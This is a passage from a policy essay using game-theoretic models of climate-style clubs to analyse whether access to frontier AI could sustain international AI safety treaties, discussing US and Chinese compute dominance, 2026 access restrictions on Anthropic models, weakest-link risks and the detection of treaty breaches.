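In the research-club models, every member brings research that the others can use. Frontier AI comes from far fewer countries. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures computing by the electrical power it needs, puts China's share at about 11 per cent. It projects that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, leaving the United States with about 69 per cent.

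### Suppliers and users

The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most leading models come from the United States and China. The Next Web (2026), citing the same report, says American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice as many as the year before. Res Publica puts the figures at 59 and 35, with only a handful from European laboratories. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, yet in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in Stanford HAI's comparison.

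Most other countries use frontier AI without supplying any, so the assumption of symmetry fails. In Silva and Yamaguchi's networks, the suppliers would be hubs and the users spokes.

Suppose that one of the six countries in the example supplies frontier AI to the other five, and that access is worth W to each of them. The supplier needs nothing from the users, so it loses no access by staying out of the treaty. But it can decide whether users must sign to get access. The table gives the supplier's payoff from abatement, excluding what it earns from selling access.

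| What the supplier does | Signatories | Supplier's payoff from abatement | Smallest W that keeps the users in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, and gives access only to signatories | 6 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Stays out, but gives access only to signatories | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Stays out, and gives access to everyone | 3 | 6 | – |

The supplier does best when it makes the users follow rules that it does not follow itself. The users would prefer that the supplier join the treaty, because each would then get 12.5 from abatement instead of 8, but they have nothing they could withhold to make it join.

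The second arrangement would work less well in practice than in this example, because the example assumes that every country can reduce the danger equally. A treaty binding only countries that buy access to frontier AI would cover few of the developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

### The United States and China

The United States would lose little by refusing a safety treaty, because its own companies develop the models and own most of the computing power. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

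The United States' weak point is its dependence on TSMC's chips. Taiwan could in principle supply them only if the United States adopted safety rules. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and TSMC would lose its largest customers if it withheld the chips.

The United States already leads something like a club, though it is built around supply chains and rivalry with China. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an alliance for secure semiconductor supplies whose members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Israel and, since February 2026, India. In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

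The United States might still sign a safety treaty to reduce the danger to itself. In that case the public good would attract it, and the club would add no incentive.

The United States already withholds from China much of what a club would offer, so threatening to exclude China would change little. An offer of membership could be valuable, especially if it included advanced chips, but American policy is moving in the other direction. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported a rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and requires licences for five more countries. China also has its own models, which are only months behind, so it would gain less from access to American models than a country with none.

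China can also supply countries that the United States excludes. In June 2026, China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with the G7's discussion of giving only trusted partners access to American models. A country that lost American access for breaking safety rules could turn to China. Carraro and Siniscalco ruled out this possibility by allowing only one club. If both suppliers imposed the same safety conditions, users could not avoid them by switching, but each supplier could then win customers by relaxing its own.

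The two suppliers, the United States and China, would therefore have to agree first. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that other states would have a powerful incentive to sign if these two adopted a treaty with trade incentives. Access to frontier AI could then persuade the states that use it to join, but something else would have to keep the United States and China in the agreement.

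*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could help enforce AI agreements. It treats the problem as a race between two states or blocs, either of which can break an agreement and restart the race. An agreement is more stable if the first side to break it gains only a small advantage, and if keeping it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe.

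Suppose each side values winning the race at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If breaking the agreement first raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, its expected gain is 10, so it should keep the agreement if a renewed race would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 point. If breaking it first raises the chance of winning by 30 points, the added risk must exceed 3 points. A government that doubts the danger would break the agreement in either case.

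### Would members want to share a lead?

Carraro and Siniscalco recognised that a member's payoff can fall when a club admits too many competitors. Whether this happens with AI depends on how countries use it. A hospital in Lyon that diagnoses patients with a frontier model loses nothing when a hospital in Osaka does the same. A software company loses part of its advantage when its competitors get the same model. Military advantage depends on having better technology than the enemy. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said in June 2026 that the most capable models, used in drones and cyber security, were now "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare".

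*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) presents a model of a race to AGI in which the participants compete for the prize but share the danger. Let V be the value of AGI, S the follower's share of it, π the chance that the system is safe, D the damage to each participant if it is not, and I the cost of development. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

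follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

π rises with the time participants spend on safety research before deployment. Suppose that V is 100, D is 50, I is 10 and π is 0.8. If S rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the follower's payoff goes from −2 to 14 and the leader's from 52 to 36, so the leader loses what the follower gains. If S instead stays at 0.1 and π rises to 0.9, the leader's payoff rises to 66 and the follower's to 4, ignoring the cost of any delay. A leader therefore has reason to share safety methods while keeping its lead.

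The prize in this model has a fixed value, but wider use of AI can raise total output. The formulas therefore fit military advantage better than the use of AI in hospitals.

US officials have often described the country's lead in AI as something to protect. When the Commerce Department approved Fable 5's return, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government had first restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions that it trusted. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) attributed the controls to concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might misuse such systems.

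Allies also had difficulty getting access. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported from the June summit that delegates had discussed exempting a limited number of countries or companies from the American ban. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from the conservative outlet Human Events, relayed a report that the administration would refuse allies access.

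Supporters of wider access also cited security, saying that access would help G7 countries defend themselves against cyberattacks by rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, argued more broadly to Nolan that no one country should be able to use the technology to dominate the others.

AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer a wide market. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a fault it considered narrow did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

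The threat of exclusion works only when rivalry is moderate, as in the six-country example, but rivalry over AI varies between pairs of countries. The United States has little to fear from Portugal's use of its models but believes it has a great deal to fear from China's. It would therefore be most willing to admit countries that develop few dangerous models and least willing to admit China, the only other country that develops many.

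Members could reduce this conflict by sharing models without their most useful military abilities, as Anthropic does when it filters hacking requests to Fable 5. But a restricted model is worth less to a country that wants it for defence.

### When access adds to the danger

Access can change the level of danger, so its payoff cannot simply be added to the payoff from safety. In ETC-RICE, shared research could raise emissions by speeding up growth. Wider access to frontier AI could similarly raise the danger by helping criminals or enabling more developers to compete.

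Suppose that each country with access to frontier AI imposes an expected loss of h on every country, including itself. A country that leaves the club loses access worth W but avoids its own contribution to the danger. It therefore stays in a coalition of k if

(k−1)(k−3)/2 + h ≤ W.

With six countries, access must be worth 7.5 to each if h is 0, and 9.5 if h is 2. The added risk also makes members less willing to admit another country. A sixth signatory's extra abatement is worth 4.5 to each of the other five, so they would refuse to admit that country if h were above 4.5. This assumes that an excluded country has no other source of AI. If it would otherwise run an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, refusing it access could make everyone less safe.

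Even specialists disagree about the size of h. Anthropic believed the June order responded to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass. If so, blocking Fable 5 prevented almost no harm. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders could not weigh the two positions.

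Access can also reduce the danger. Rose and colleagues reported that no European bank had Mythos in June 2026, although experts believed it could make attacks on banks much more powerful. For vetted defenders such as Project Glasswing's partners, h may be negative, which would make membership easier to sustain but exclusion harder to justify. Cutting off a bank that uses the model to repair its systems also makes its customers and its partners abroad less safe.

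Exclusion may also speed up the AI race. After the June order, politicians across Europe called for the continent to develop its own models faster. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised the UK for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. If countries react to exclusion by weakening their safety rules, the club damages the public good it was meant to protect.

### Safety that depends on the least careful developer

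Emissions cuts add up across countries, so if one country refuses to make them, the others' cuts still slow climate change. Some AI risks are different, because if one developer releases a model that helps anyone make a dangerous pathogen, the other developers' precautions give little protection. Economists call this kind of safety a weakest-link public good because it depends on the smallest contribution.

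The six-country example can represent this with one change. Taking q units of care still costs a country q²/2, but each country now gains 6 for every unit of care taken by the least careful country, instead of 1 for every unit taken by all six combined. If all six take the same amount of care, the payoffs are the same as before. The table shows payoffs relative to what each country gets when all six take one unit.

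| Outcome | Contributions add up | Lowest contribution counts |
|---|---|---|
| All six cooperate: payoff to each | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| One holds out: its own payoff | 20 | 0 |
| One holds out: payoff to each of the other five | 8 | 0 |

In the weakest-link case, one hold-out destroys the whole gain, because the other five countries go back to one unit of care rather than provide extra care that achieves nothing. But the hold-out does not benefit either. A country that cuts its care from six units to five saves 5.5 and loses 6, so a treaty of all six would hold without a club.

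If every country expects the others to take only two units of care, none has reason to take three. This is an assurance problem, in which countries will cooperate if they are confident that the others will too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares failures of coordination in several fields, suggests that restraint in AI may be a problem of this kind. In its account of climate change, by contrast, a country gains a competitive edge by polluting, regardless of what the others do.

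*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead describes ordinary free-riding, in which each actor relies on the others' investments in safety. Both accounts can be right about different risks. Published research on how to control AI systems helps every developer, including those that didn't fund it, whereas preventing the release of a catastrophic model requires every capable developer to be careful.

Competition can again tempt countries to be less careful, even when safety depends on the weakest link. Suppose that a country gains 3 for each unit by which it is less careful than the others. Dropping from six units of care to five then gains it 8.5 in savings and commercial advantage and loses it 6. The others follow, since their extra care is wasted. They stop at three units, where a further small reduction would lose as much as it gained. Each country then has a gain of 8 instead of 12.5, and none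 has an advantage over the others.

A club could be most useful here for winning over a single reluctant country. Suppose one government thinks the danger is exaggerated and values each unit of safety at 1 instead of 6. It would lose 12.5 by raising its care from one unit to six, but the other five would lose 62.5 in total if it refused. Offering it access worth 12.5 would leave them better off, although other governments might then pretend to be reluctant too.

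The least careful developer may also be in a supplier country. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt from the government's new voluntary safety review. The exemption makes some sense while these models are less capable than closed ones, but it could matter a great deal if one became dangerously capable, because developers cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

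### Would a supplier cut off an ally?

In ETC-RICE, the European Union wanted American research, so it would not shut the United States out. An AI supplier that excludes a country loses revenue and goodwill but keeps the technology, so in this respect the threat of exclusion is more credible for AI than for a research club.

The order of 12 June 2026 is the clearest evidence that a government will accept such losses, because it cut off even America's closest allies. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5.

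No ally had broken a safety rule. The US government cut off access because of a suspected fault in the model, and it negotiated the return of access with Anthropic, not with the countries that had lost it. Axios noted that it was unclear what the company had changed. The United States has shown that it can cut off its allies, but nobody yet knows whether it would do so to punish weak regulation.

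The order may even have made a future club harder to run, because countries must believe they will keep their access if they follow the rules. If a country has a one-in-four chance of being cut off whatever it does, compliance preserves only three-quarters of the value of access, and in the six-country example W must rise from 7.5 to 10.

Changes of government add to this uncertainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that cooperation on AI safety requires commitments lasting years or decades, but new leaders may abandon what their predecessors negotiated.

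Excluding a country also encourages it to find other suppliers. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but lead allies to reduce their dependence later. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands call access to frontier AI critical infrastructure. A rival club could form if the EU pools computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, as Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed.

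Europe could not replace American AI quickly. In plans from early June, the European Commission aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The plans call for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not confirmed how to finance it. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should try to match American systems if they are only a few percentage points better. If more governments decide that matching them is not worthwhile, they will fear exclusion less.

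Companies control most frontier models, which complicates the threat of exclusion. A company that cuts off a country loses sales at once, while the benefits of a safety treaty go to everyone, so it has little reason to enforce one voluntarily. The company also has to make the exclusion work. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies using a restricted model might have to control access by foreign employees and access through internal tools and autonomous agents.

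Governments can order companies to comply, and the US government has begun to take more control over access. Until July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided who could use their most powerful models. That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the change, that the administration was now choosing which companies and organisations got access. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases.

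By October, the government had not published the framework for its reviews. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A country cannot adjust its behaviour to keep its access if it does not know the conditions. Exclusion would therefore be more credible under published rules that also bind suppliers than under case-by-case decisions.

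### Detecting a breach

A country could also sign the treaty, keep its access to frontier AI and secretly ignore the safety rules. In the six-country example, leaving openly brings a country 7.5, because the other five respond by reducing their own abatement. A secret breach brings it 12.5, because they carry on as before. Suppose that members detect a breach with probability d and then withdraw access worth W. A country keeps its promises if

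dW ≥ 7.5d + 12.5(1 − d).

W must be 7.5 if detection is certain, about 11.7 if members detect three breaches in four, 20 if they detect half, and 45 if they detect a quarter.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, but it is much harder to see whether a developer tested a model properly or ignored a worrying result. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists the difficulty of verifying software as one of the main obstacles to enforcing AI agreements. Monitoring is easier because there are few frontier developers, so each has only a few rivals to watch. But the Pigouvian Matchmaker paper cautions that participants must still bear the cost of negotiating and verifying each agreement.

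Countries could work on this problem together before they agree on a club. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by an international group of scientists, lists certain verification methods among the areas where competitors benefit from cooperating. If better methods raised the chance of detection from a quarter to three-quarters, the value of access needed to deter a breach would fall from 45 to about 11.7. If models improved at a steady rate, extending the members' lead from four months to ten would have a smaller effect, making access only two and a half times as valuable.
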